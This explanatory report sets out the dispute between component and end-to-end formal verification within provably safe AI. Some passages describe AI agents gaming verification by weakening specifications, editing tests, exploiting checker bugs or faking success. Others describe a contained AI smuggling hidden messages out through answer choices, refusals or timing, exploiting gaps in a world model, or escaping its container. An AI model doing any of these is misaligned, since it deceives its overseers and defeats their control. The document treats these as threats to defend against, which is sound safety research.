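# Verified components or end-to-end guarantees: a disagreement among advocates of provably safe AI

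## What a proof can and cannot guarantee

Provably safe AI is an approach to AI safety that seeks mathematical proof that a system will not cause certain harms. Its central technique is formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a written specification in every case the proof covers. Makers of processors, aircraft software and cryptographic code have used it for decades. In the 2020s some computer scientists began to argue that AI needs it too. Developers usually train a model towards good behaviour and then test it, but tests give evidence only about the situations somebody tried.

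Advocates of provably safe AI disagree about what to prove. Some verify limited things now, such as a piece of critical software, the controller of a particular machine, or a program that an AI has just written. Others think this doesn't reduce the main danger, which is what a general AI does to the world outside its own code, and that only a guarantee covering those effects is enough. Both groups use the same mathematics, so it helps to begin with an example small enough to understand completely.

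### One small program

Take a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers. In Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs, the program takes one line. The claim about it takes a few more:

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat := if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_ok (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b)
```

The lines after the word "theorem" are the specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. In English, this one means that the result is at least as big as each input and is one of the two inputs.

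The proof has two cases. If a is at most b, the program returns b, which is at least as big as both inputs and is one of them. Otherwise a is greater than b, and the program returns a, which meets the same conditions. There are no other cases, so the claim is true of every pair of whole numbers. Testing could not establish this, because even if the inputs had to fit in 64 bits, there would be more than 10^38 pairs to try.

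Without its last line, the specification requires only a result at least as big as each input, so a program that adds the two numbers meets it. One could write a flawless proof that this program is correct, but the program would be useless to anyone who wanted the larger number. Nothing in the mathematics reveals the mistake, so a person has to read the specification and notice that it requires too little.

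A small program called a proof checker can check the proof itself. It accepts a proof only if every step is valid, no matter who or what wrote it. In Lean, this checker is the kernel. *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean's designers keep the kernel small and separate to make the whole system more trustworthy. The rest of Lean, including its search tools, can be any size because everything it produces must pass through the kernel in a minimal language.

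A proof still depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice but is not itself proved. For the small program above, it includes Lean's kernel, the compiler that turns the text into machine code, the runtime (the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on), the operating system and the processor.

A larger program shows how much this can matter. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. According to one of the main theorems, compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone does not guarantee any compression. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes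 how its author then set an AI agent to break the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed inputs, for about 19 hours and more than 105 million runs.

It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had verified. The parser used the file size declared in an archive's header without checking it, so a tiny file with a declared size of exabytes crashed the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which allocated n + 24 bytes to store n bytes of data. When n was close to the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum could wrap around to 23, and the program could then write an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes of space. This bug affected every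 version of Lean up to that point, and a 156-byte file could trigger it.

The proof showed what it was meant to show, but the program was still open to attack, and both outcomes are typical. Verifiers can shrink the trusted computing base by proving more of what lies underneath, but at some depth they lack the tools to continue. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project to carry proof from a written specification down to a chip design. Lean's kernel checks the step from the specification to the design files, but later steps depend on a different kind of automated comparison because no general tool yet exists to bring ordinary hardware descriptions into Lean.

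### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

A proof can take great ingenuity to find but none to check. This makes formal verification attractive to people who worry about AI, because it lets them use a system they do not trust.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) remarks on its "vast size". Nobody needs to read the whole proof to know whether each step follows, because Lean checks the steps. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where a prover supplies a certificate and a verifier checks it. The search for a proof can be complex and unreliable so long as the small checker is sound. *Keel* (2026) applies this approach to a checker meant to run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and examine proofs that small programs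 are safe to run there. AI tools helped to write both the checker and the proofs about it, but the developers do not rely on the AI's claims, because Lean checked all of those proofs.

The work left for people is narrower but not easy. In *AI with Authority*, no human reviews any proof, and review consists of confirming that the proof checked and that the statement is the one intended. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) likewise leaves the answer for the verifier to check and the question for the human.

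An AI agent trying to pass verification has a reason to tamper with the specification its work is checked against. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and all the proofs, lists this among the ways an agent might cheat. The agent can weaken the specification until it is trivial, insert a command that makes the checker skip a step, edit the tests, exploit a bug in the checker, or report a success that never happened. In response, the designers let a specification into the trusted base only after a human has reviewed it, and freeze it from then on. They concede that a wrong specification can still be frozen.

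The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and prescribes a strict routine for high-risk uses, including "unaligned AI". A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool called comparator builds the AI's proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, the tool replays the proof through Lean's kernel or an independently written checker, or both, and confirms that the AI proved the theorem the person wrote. Even then, according to the manual, the user must assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the tool and the sandbox work, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the person wrote the right statement.

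Bugs in proof checkers are a real concern. In July 2026, Lean's developers repaired a kernel bug that had let a malicious program prove any statement, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the exploit worked even against comparator. But such a bug is a fault in one program. Other people can find it, a second checker may well not share it, and a single repair protects everyone who updates. Neither a second checker nor a repaired one will catch a wrong specification, because every checker will accept a valid proof that a system meets it.

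### From a program to the world

For the small program above, "what the system does" means returning a number. For an AI that gives medical advice, runs a power station or manages money, the effects that matter happen outside the computer. A proof about those effects needs some mathematical description of the outside world.

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and 14 colleagues set out a framework for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They used the name guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI, for approaches that combine three components to reach a quantitative guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be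 a certainty or a bound on a probability.

The certificate holds only "relative to the world model", so it tells us about reality only as far as the model is right. The definition therefore requires the model to cover all the safety-relevant future effects of the AI's outputs. This is easy for a program that compares two numbers but very hard for a chatbot that answers questions about chemistry, because the chatbot's effects depend on what the reader decides to do.

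Dalrymple and colleagues do not treat this as all or nothing. They grade each component on a scale of its own:

- World models run from 0 to 5. At 0 there is no explicit model, at 1 a learned simulator that nobody can look inside. Further up come models that human experts have audited, and near the top models with a proof that they faithfully simplify the laws of physics.
- Safety specifications run from 0, where there is none, to 7.
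- Verifiers run from 0 to 10, starting with no quantitative assurance, passing through testing and statistical estimates, and ending in formal proof.

A high grade in one area does not make up for a low grade in another. The program that returns the larger number has the best kind of proof, but that proof establishes almost nothing about the world. Similarly, even a perfect proof about a learned simulator applies only to the simulator, not to what it simulates.

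The specification scale matters most. At level 3, people write a limited set of safety properties by hand. For a car, these might be that it never exceeds a set speed and never follows another car too closely to brake in time. Engineers can write such rules, debate them, and find the gaps. At level 7, the specification captures everything that humans might want, in every context. It would have to define what counts as harm, to whom, and how to weigh one harm against another, all precisely enough to prove theorems about. Nobody has written anything like it. Besides being longer, it would be harder to review, because a reviewer would already have to know everything that people want, whereas a following-distance rule only has to be compared with what drivers need.

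A world model can be learned from data, which scales well but makes the model hard to audit, or written by experts, which makes it easier to audit but harder to scale. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would offer both advantages by learning a predictive model while building a symbolic summary of it that a verifier can analyse. The paper presents this as a vision and cites early results in which researchers learned models with measurable error.

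### What a small error costs

A measured error is useful only if it is small enough, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a bound that shows how small that is. Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, is safe in the world model. Suppose also that at each step, whatever has happened so far, the chance that the world departs from the model is at most e. Then the first step goes as modelled with probability at least 1 − e. Given that it did, so does the second, and so on, and the probabilities multiply. As long as nothing departs from the model, events are following a course that the proof covers. So the policy stays safe for n steps with probability at least

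(1 − e)^n.

Suppose e is 0.001, so the model is right 99.9% of the time. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 99% over ten steps, 90% over a hundred, and 37% over a thousand. A controller that makes one decision a second takes a thousand steps in under 17 minutes. Guaranteeing 99% safety over a year of such decisions would require a model that is wrong no more than about three times in ten billion.

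The 37% figure is a lower bound on the chance of staying safe. The true chance may be far higher, because most errors in a model are harmless. A delivery robot that misjudges the colour of a door, for example, will probably hurt no one. But the advantage of this approach over ordinary testing is that it proves a lower bound, and 37% is too low to serve as a guarantee of safety.

The bound also requires the error rate e to hold whatever has happened so far, including in unusual situations the AI has steered itself into. An error rate measured on ordinary data does not show that it will. If e is only an average over all the ways events might go, multiplying the steps' success probabilities is no longer valid. The guaranteed probability of no errors is then only 1 − n × e, which is zero for the same thousand steps.

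A sound overapproximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps more. Anything proved safe in the model is therefore safe in reality, so e is zero and the guarantee does not decay however long the system runs. Engineers can build such a model for some machines, for example by assuming the worst brakes and the slipperiest road. One of the main points in dispute is whether anyone can build a useful one for people or other living things.

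### Two readings of one framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives examples ranging from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. For code translation, the world model needs little more than the rules of the two programming languages, and the specification is that the new program behaves as the old one did. Existing verifiers already do something close to this. An AI meant to stabilise the climate would need a model of the atmosphere and of how economies and governments would respond to its proposals, along with a specification of which outcomes are acceptable to the people who would live with them.

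One definition covers both tasks. The paper's authors include people known for verifying software and hardware, such as Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia, and people known for warning about advanced AI, such as Bengio and Stuart Russell. They could all accept the definition without agreeing on which end of the range mattered more, or on whether work at the easy end leads to the hard end.

In this report, incrementalists are advocates who put component guarantees first. A component guarantee is a proof about one bounded artefact, such as a network gateway or a braking controller. Maximalists hold that only an end-to-end guarantee is enough, which is a proof or probability bound that covers all of an AI system's safety-relevant effects on the world.

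Few people fit either label perfectly. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the paper, has argued that only provable guarantees can keep very powerful AI under control, which sounds maximalist. Yet slides from the Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, list his Beneficial AI Foundation as a partner in Signal Shot. That project is clearly component work, since it aims to verify the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal and the code that implements it.

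## The case for end-to-end guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Steve Omohundro founded Beneficial AI Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper's argument draws more on computer security than on the study of neural networks.

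### The argument from a stronger opponent

Tegmark and Omohundro begin by assuming an opponent: an AGI that has turned against people, or works for someone malicious, and will search people's defences for weaknesses. Engineers often assume that faults occur by chance, so a fault that appears once in a billion uses may be tolerable, but an intelligent opponent will look for that one use. Tegmark (2023) said in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent opponent.

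The next step uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property of such a system has no proof, "there must be a way to violate it". A powerful enough AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists.

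Tegmark and Omohundro grant that a system could be safe without anyone having written down a proof, but they point out that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence to decide whether to trust it. A capable adversary can manipulate both, but it cannot forge a valid proof. In their words, "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

The last step of the argument is that proofs must cover everything an AGI can influence, because it does harm only by acting on the world and could act through any of these things. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it by drone. They want a barrier at every stage. The design software would release only designs with a proof of safety, the chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and the synthesis machine and drone would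 not operate without a proof. They call these barriers "provable contracts", which are secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. In *Regulating AGI* (2025), Omohundro extends the idea to law. He expects AGI to be able to hide where it came from, which would defeat rules based on liability, so he wants regulators to rely on provable contracts instead.

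The logical step is sound in principle. If a system has finitely many states, examining them all either finds a violation or proves that there is none. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof can be far shorter than such a search, like the two-case proof about the larger of two numbers, but nobody can count on finding a short one. So a system with no known proof of safety may have a flaw, or it may be safe but hard to prove safe. Presuming it unsafe is a cautious policy, but the theorem does not require it.

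An opponent may also miss some flaws that exist. For example, the rule that nobody can enter a computer without the right 128-bit key is, strictly speaking, false, because an intruder might guess the key. But trying every key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10^19 years, and intelligence doesn't help with pure guessing. A lock like this needs a proof that the chance of a break-in is tiny. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for this by including in their list of research problems proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below a specified limit.

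Critics have taken the argument as a promise that proof will easily make AI safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, among other things, that the weights of a large model (the numbers it learns in training) are intractable to reason about. Omohundro replied in a comment on Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He denied that formal verification "suddenly makes safety and security problems easy", but claimed that a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is "very likely to be unsafe" and that AI will get better at finding the weaknesses.

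This is a claim about odds, so it is easier to defend than the one based on Gödel's theorem. The security holes that accumulate in large programs give some reason to believe it. But it does not establish whether anyone can produce the proof for a system as complex as an AGI. If nobody can, the natural conclusion is to keep the system from acting at all, and Tegmark accepts that. He thinks AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug with no figures on its side effects.

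### The gatekeeper

The main technical reason for wanting an end-to-end guarantee is that proving physical safety requires a model of the world outside the computer. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, grants that a proof about a program's inputs and outputs alone can cover some useful properties, such as robustness to inputs altered to fool the system, but not physical safety.

Dalrymple wrote *Safeguarded AI* as the plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Its central device is a gatekeeper, a checker that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. One of his suggested uses is balancing an electricity grid, which might go like this:

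1. Engineers use AI to help them write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, for instance that the chance of a blackout in the next day stays below one in a million. People audit both.
2. An AI trains a controller for the grid, in a form that is as easy as possible to verify.
3. An AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification from every starting condition the model allows.
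4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, examines the proof. If the proof fails, the controller never touches the grid.

Nobody has to trust the AI that trained the controller or the AI that found the proof. Nobody has to prove anything about a large model's weights either, which is Ammann's answer to Hatfield-Dodds. The guarantee concerns the world model, and any neural networks inside that model would be small. The guarantee improves on testing because it covers every starting condition.

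### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple had sketched a much larger scheme in December 2022, writing under his online name, davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed separating three jobs that a single neural network usually does at once: modelling the world, planning, and acting. People can then inspect the model and the goals before anything acts on them. *The Open Agency Model*, by Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, presents a similar idea under a similar name. It recommends "open agencies", in which people delegate planning and implementation to AI systems, over a single opaque agent.

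In davidad's version, AI services would draft pieces of a scientific world model, and people would review them much as programmers review each other's code. Other services would help human representatives express, in the model's language, what they wanted. A planner would search for policies, and a verified simulator would look for ways each policy could fail. A bargaining procedure would then select a policy, and the representatives would decide together whether to deploy it. The scheme was meant to cover the whole planet and to run for perhaps decades, until people had solved the harder problem of giving AI good values.

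The world model would not need to be exactly right. Where scientists are unsure of a probability, the model would hold a range, and a policy would pass only if it were safe throughout the range. Suppose a plan fails only if a certain pump breaks, and experts put the chance of that between 1% and 3%. The plan is then guaranteed at least a 97% chance of success, even if the experts' best guess is 98%. More uncertainty weakens the guarantee, but it still holds as long as the true probability is within the range.

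The specification would not have to capture everything people want, either. Davidad compared it to the law, which identifies some things as definitely bad and has reduced bad things overall without defining the good life. He was looking for measurable features of the future such that keeping all of them near zero would make human survival very likely.

End-to-end guarantees appeal to people who worry about deceptive AI because, if a policy provably meets the specification in the world model, it does not matter whether the AI that found it was scheming. But the approach depended on three things that nobody had shown to be possible. People would have to understand a world model detailed enough to cover every critical process, the features that ensure survival would have to exist, and checking a policy against those features would have to become practical in time. Davidad expected any failure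 to come to light before deployment and so to be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

That expectation is open to doubt. A commenter who summarised the plan beneath the post noted that finding such a policy is nearly the same task as building and aligning an AGI, and that an AI capable of finding it would put "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. Such an AI could exploit whatever the model leaves out to look for a policy that is safe in the model but harmful in reality. The proof would pass checking, and nothing would look wrong until after deployment. The commenter also thought that if the mathematics worked, somebody should be able to show it in a toy example, and reported that davidad agreed and had this on his list. By March 2024 davidad was describing the post as largely outdated and referring readers to *Safeguarded AI*.

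### Taking the knowledge out of the network

In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes letting the most powerful neural networks learn, turning what they have learned into formally verified software, and deploying that software instead of the networks themselves. If Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, nobody would put him on board to steer. They would ask him to write the program, and then they would verify it.

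Tegmark and Omohundro had explained in 2023 why this need not sacrifice performance. A neural network learns well because a small change to its parameters makes a small change to its errors, so training can improve it step by step. A search through all possible programs can't improve gradually in this way. Once training ends, however, the network is only one way of running the algorithm it learned, and ordinary code could run the same algorithm as fast.

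They saw two ways to get the code. An AI could write it directly along with the proof, an approach Tegmark now calls vericoding. Or a second AI could examine the first one's neural network and work out the algorithm it uses. The second approach builds on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

Tegmark described a small success with the second approach. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same thing. They rewrote the program in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

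Addition is an unusually favourable case, because everyone knew exactly what the right answer was before the network learned anything. Extraction makes an AI's workings readable, but people still have to supply the specification, and nobody can write down what makes a translation good or a diagnosis right. If someone extracted a translator from a language model, they could prove narrow properties, such as that the program never opens a network connection, but they would have no theorem to prove about the quality of its translations.

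It is also unclear how much of a network's knowledge anyone can extract. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with the system's intelligence. Cats cannot write code, people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and a superintelligence might write down much more. He also suspects that most of a language model's parameters store facts and only a small part holds the algorithms that need proofs. However, a medical program with a perfect algorithm and one wrong dose would still be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro noticed that if an AI can explain its own knowledge only once it reaches AGI, the method becomes available after the dangerous system already exists.

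### Questions with only one right answer

Dalrymple proposes a way to use a superintelligence that nobody has made safe or understood. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he suggests treating such an AI "kind of like uranium" and putting it in an engineered containment vessel. He regards the vessel as the easy part and thinks one could hold a superintelligence for at least another 20 or 30 years. But the AI is useful only if somebody takes its answers out of the vessel, and a malicious AI could hide messages in them.

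Suppose engineers ask an AI for a protective mask of a certain cost, weight and efficiency, and 1,024 designs meet the specification. The AI may return any of them, and since 1,024 is 2^10, its choice can carry 10 bits of information to anyone who knows the code, such as an accomplice or another AI. Checking the design against the specification won't reveal the message, because all 1,024 designs would pass.

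Real designs leave room for far more than ten bits. If a mask has 100 dimensions and each can take any of eight values within its tolerance, there are 8^100 acceptable designs. The choice among them carries 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of ordinary text.

Dalrymple's remedy is to ask only questions that have a single best answer. The engineers add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers that they do not care about in themselves, such as making the surface as smooth as possible and then making its curvature as uniform as possible. The AI must return a design with a proof that no other design ranks as high. If each tiebreaker halved the number of remaining designs, ten would reduce 1,024 designs to one. A criterion such as lowest weight can eliminate nearly all the candidates at once. The AI can then only answer or decline, and that choice carries 1 bit of information.

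The limit applies to each question separately. The AI can choose which questions to decline, so a thousand questions allow up to 1,000 bits. Even if the operators shut it down after its tenth refusal, the pattern of refusals could carry about 78 bits. A commenter on Ammann's essay pointed out that the AI might also signal through its response time or energy use. Those leaks seem manageable, for instance by releasing every answer at a fixed hour, but each needs its own barrier.

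Uniqueness also doesn't make the answer harmless. If someone asks for the cheapest chemical with certain properties and forgets to exclude poisons, the unique correct answer may be a poison. Dalrymple therefore restricts the method to uses where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard.

Another commenter on Ammann's essay had asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people limited powerful AI to tasks like these. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple estimated that tasks with specifiable, unique solutions generate around 5 to 12% of GDP. If that holds worldwide, it comes to roughly $5 trillion to $13 trillion a year, based on the $105 trillion that Tegmark and Omohundro cite for world output in 2023. Dalrymple gave no breakdown, so the range is best read as an informed guess.

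By Dalrymple's own numbers, the plan still excludes at least 88% of the economy, and he calls the permitted share "way less" than what unrestricted use would offer. The excluded work includes lesson plans and legal strategies, which have no single best version that anyone could specify. A company or country that ignored the restriction would have all the excluded work to itself, so the plan works only if everyone with enough computing power accepts the same limits. In 2024 Dalrymple argued that accepting them could be rational if the safe route took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. His GDP estimate doesn't show whether the plan would meet that 5% threshold, because the estimate is a share of the present economy and the threshold is a share of what unconstrained AI might one day be worth. He has since stopped expecting such cooperation.

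The estimate also shows how an end-to-end guarantee might become achievable. The guarantee would cover every way the AI's answers could affect the world, as maximalists require, but only because the AI would be allowed very few kinds of answer.

### Whether narrow proofs are worthless or only insufficient

All of these advocates see some value in narrow verification. Tegmark and Omohundro urge people to begin with specifications that are much easier to write than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as preventing computer break-ins, cryptocurrency theft and attacks on critical infrastructure. To the objection that work on provable safety is premature until someone can specify "Don't harm humans", they reply that easily specified properties, in cybersecurity for example, can already bring "huge wins for AI safety".

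They also propose several devices that people could build without a model of the whole world. One is an AI program with an expiry date, after which the hardware will not run it. Another works only in permitted places. A third is a chip that needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, so that whoever issues the tokens can slow an AI down or stop it. Omohundro considers such hardware important because provable protections for it would allow firm limits on how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself.

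By the definitions used here, a proof about one of these chips is a component guarantee. Yet it would constrain any AI that ran on the chip, however intelligent, and nobody would have to define harm to write the specification. It would not constrain an AI on other chips, and stopping an AI helps only if somebody realises in time that it needs stopping.

Dalrymple's record is similar. His ARIA programme aimed first at a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. In *flexHEG*, a talk on hardware security, he credits HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, with showing that people can build software "completely free of exploitable bugs". The essay *Keep the Future Human*, which endorses the general idea, says proofs are possible today for quite short programs and simple properties, and expresses hope that AI will extend them to the software that surrounds an AI and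 even to AI itself.

Maximalists deny that verifying individual components is enough. For example, a verified login system keeps out intruders who lack a password, but it cannot stop an AI from persuading an employee to hand one over. Tegmark and Omohundro call AGI that comes with its own proof and runs on hardware that requires one "the only hope for a guaranteed solution to the control problem".

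Tegmark and Omohundro go further and describe the easier projects as "valuable steps toward solving the proof-carrying AGI challenge", but they give little support for this. They observe that large programs divide into parts that people can verify separately, and they expect AI to build large libraries of proved parts. That is a good reason to expect bigger verified programs, but an end-to-end guarantee of safety also needs a definition of harm, which no library of verified code contains.

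Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the whole approach, questioned whether narrow work counts as AI safety. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he wrote that better software security would be great "but it's not really an AI safety agenda", though he later added that it could be part of one. He also complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary, though he acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different people. The complaint still applies to Dalrymple's contained superintelligence, where the danger comes from AI in general but the guarantee covers at most about an eighth of the economy.

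Even so, maximalists need component guarantees. An AI could escape through a bug in its container, and a faulty proof checker would let it pass off a false proof as valid. The container and the checker are bounded pieces of software and hardware, and somebody would have to verify both before a gatekeeper could guarantee anything.

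## The case for verifying components now

Maximalists want verified containers and proof checkers as parts of an end-to-end guarantee. Incrementalists think such components are worth building even if that guarantee is never achieved. Some incrementalists are worried about AI, and others mainly about bad software.

### Better software or safer AI

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that, for most programs, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because users rather than developers bear the cost of the bugs. He expects AI to change this by making proofs cheap. AI also creates a new need for proofs, because somebody has to check all the code it writes, and Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove the code correct than have people review it. His argument applies even if AI isn't dangerous and only makes mistakes.

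Atlas Computing, a nonprofit led by Evan Miyazono, bases its case on AI risk. It formed in October 2023 to build tools around Dalrymple's programme, and it wants people to be able to write down safety requirements that an AI's output must provably meet. Atlas's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* adds that an AI that writes patches and exploits equally well favours attackers, because a patch takes time to reach every machine. Atlas also hopes that cheap verified tools will draw research effort away from making AI more generally capable. According to a talk on its roadmap, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024), formal verification is "our best bet" for protecting society's systems from attacks by people or AI.

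A company that only wants fewer bugs and a researcher who distrusts the AI could both use the same tool. *How to solve secure program synthesis* describes a hypothetical tool that lets people add required properties one after another while an AI keeps revising its code until the code provably has them all. The code would then be secure "regardless of model alignment", meaning whether or not the AI has good intentions.

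But the two motives can lead people to verify different software. Someone who cares about cost will verify whatever fails most expensively today, while someone who cares about AI risk may prefer software that rarely fails now but that a hostile AI would attack first.

ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, issued under the programme that Dalrymple planned, draws on people with either motive. It cites Kleppmann, Atlas Computing, a paper by Kathleen Fisher and colleagues on removing exploitable bugs through HACMS, and an essay by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. ARIA itself is concerned that AI lets more people attack software, and more cheaply.

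### Why start with a component

In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI, distinguishes two gaps. The spec-implementation gap is between a program and its specification, and a proof closes it. The world-spec gap is between the specification and what people need, and it remains even after the program is proved correct.

A component helps with the second because its specification is small enough for people to audit. Dougherty is most interested in pure functions, programs that do nothing except return a result, such as one that returns the larger of two numbers. He thinks a specification of human values, or even of a mechanical device, would leave loopholes for a powerful AI to exploit. Kleppmann agrees that writing the right specification becomes the hard part once AI writes the proofs, but he considers writing a specification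 far quicker than writing a proof by hand. ARIA requires the teams it funds to publish all their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for mistakes too.

Verifying components is also useful when the work only partly succeeds. A programme that verifies half of its planned components still has those verified components, but an end-to-end guarantee without an adequate world model guarantees nothing about the world. Atlas Computing made this point when it launched, saying that its tools should not need any results from Dalrymple's programme and should help people review what AI produces even if the larger plan stalls.

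Verifying components now also gives quick feedback. ARIA's teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying something, a separate team spends one week trying to break it, and in the last week the builders study the results and choose their next target. The attackers can watch the whole process, including the proofs. They may therefore find a false assumption about a network gateway within two months. One week of failed attacks can't show that a specification is complete, but it gives the builders some evidence, which the designers of a planetary world model would not have before they used it.

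### Closing a class of attacks

If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers find and patch 95 of them, an attacker needs only one of the remaining five. A proof that no input can make the program read or write outside its own memory rules out every flaw of that kind, including those nobody has found.

A flaw can survive decades of patching. ARIA cites a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concludes that AI bug-finders cannot settle the contest between attackers and defenders, because they help both sides equally. Ammann thinks verified software might let defenders leave that contest altogether.

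ARIA limits this claim to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending bits to a machine. Such an attack works by driving code into a state its designers did not intend, so it cannot succeed if they specify the intended states and prove that the code never leaves them. The claim does not cover an employee who gives away a password, a badly configured server, a supplier who ships tampered code, or secrets that leak through a chip's timing or power use.

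These exceptions are large. ARIA puts the pure-cyber share of the cost of cyberattacks at 30–40%, so even complete success would leave well over half. Attackers would also turn to the trusted computing base, so ARIA wants proofs to extend over time from source code to compiled programs and eventually to hardware.

### Choke points

Nobody can verify all the world's software soon, so incrementalists look for choke points, which are components that many other systems depend on for protection. Examples include network gateways, the barriers that isolate one program from another, and the code that checks software updates before installing them. One proof at a choke point can protect thousands of unverified systems.

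Suppose a water company runs 200 old control programs behind one gateway. Rewriting and verifying all 200 could take decades, and the company can't shut down its plants in the meantime. A verified gateway would keep outsiders from reaching the bugs in any of the programs. For this reason ARIA favours components that operators can fit to existing systems without redesigning them. It also judges teams on whether anyone is likely to adopt the result.

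The 200 programs still have their bugs, and an attacker who gets in without going through the gateway can exploit those bugs. If the gateway's specification omits a case, the omission exposes all 200 programs, so the specification deserves far more scrutiny than any one of them.

### A worked example: who may connect to the pump

The first example target in ARIA's call is a control plane for networks that use WireGuard, a protocol for sending encrypted traffic between devices. Each device has a secret key and a matching public key, and keeps a list of peers, the devices it will communicate with, along with their public keys and addresses. The control plane is separate software that sets each device's list.

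Suppose the water company has four devices: an engineer's laptop, a contractor's tablet, a pump controller and a billing server. Its policy lets the laptop reach the pump controller and the tablet reach the billing server, and forbids all other connections. The control plane should put the laptop and the pump controller on each other's lists, do the same for the tablet and the billing server, and send out nothing more. The tablet will then have no route to the pump controller, and the control plane will never send it any record of the pump controller's existence.

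ARIA assumes an attacker who can read or alter the control plane's messages. The attacker may try to enrol their own device, or may take over a legitimate one and use it to reach others, perhaps with access the company has already revoked.

The team must prove that, for any set of devices, identities and policy, only authenticated devices that the policy authorises can learn about a peer and reach it. They must also prove that this rule still holds after every event in a device's life, including registration, approval, a change of keys and revocation. The proof would use induction. A network with no devices obeys the rule, so if every operation preserves the rule, no sequence of operations can break it. The proof needs only one argument for each kind of operation, even though the four devices could go through endlessly many sequences.

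This would catch an easy mistake. Suppose the policy also let the tablet reach a backup server. When the contractor leaves, the revocation code removes the tablet from the billing server's list but not from the backup server's. A test that checks only the billing server will pass, but the proof will fail because an unauthorised device can still reach a peer.

The proof assumes that WireGuard's encryption works, and ARIA suggests reusing versions of WireGuard that other people have verified. It also assumes that identities are issued correctly. If the issuer certifies an impostor as the engineer, the control plane will connect the impostor to the pump controller, and the proof will still hold. The policy is an input, so if a company lets every device reach every other, the verified control plane will connect them all. An attacker who takes over the engineer's laptop can still reach the pump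 controller, because the policy allows it, but the control plane will block the laptop from reaching the billing server.

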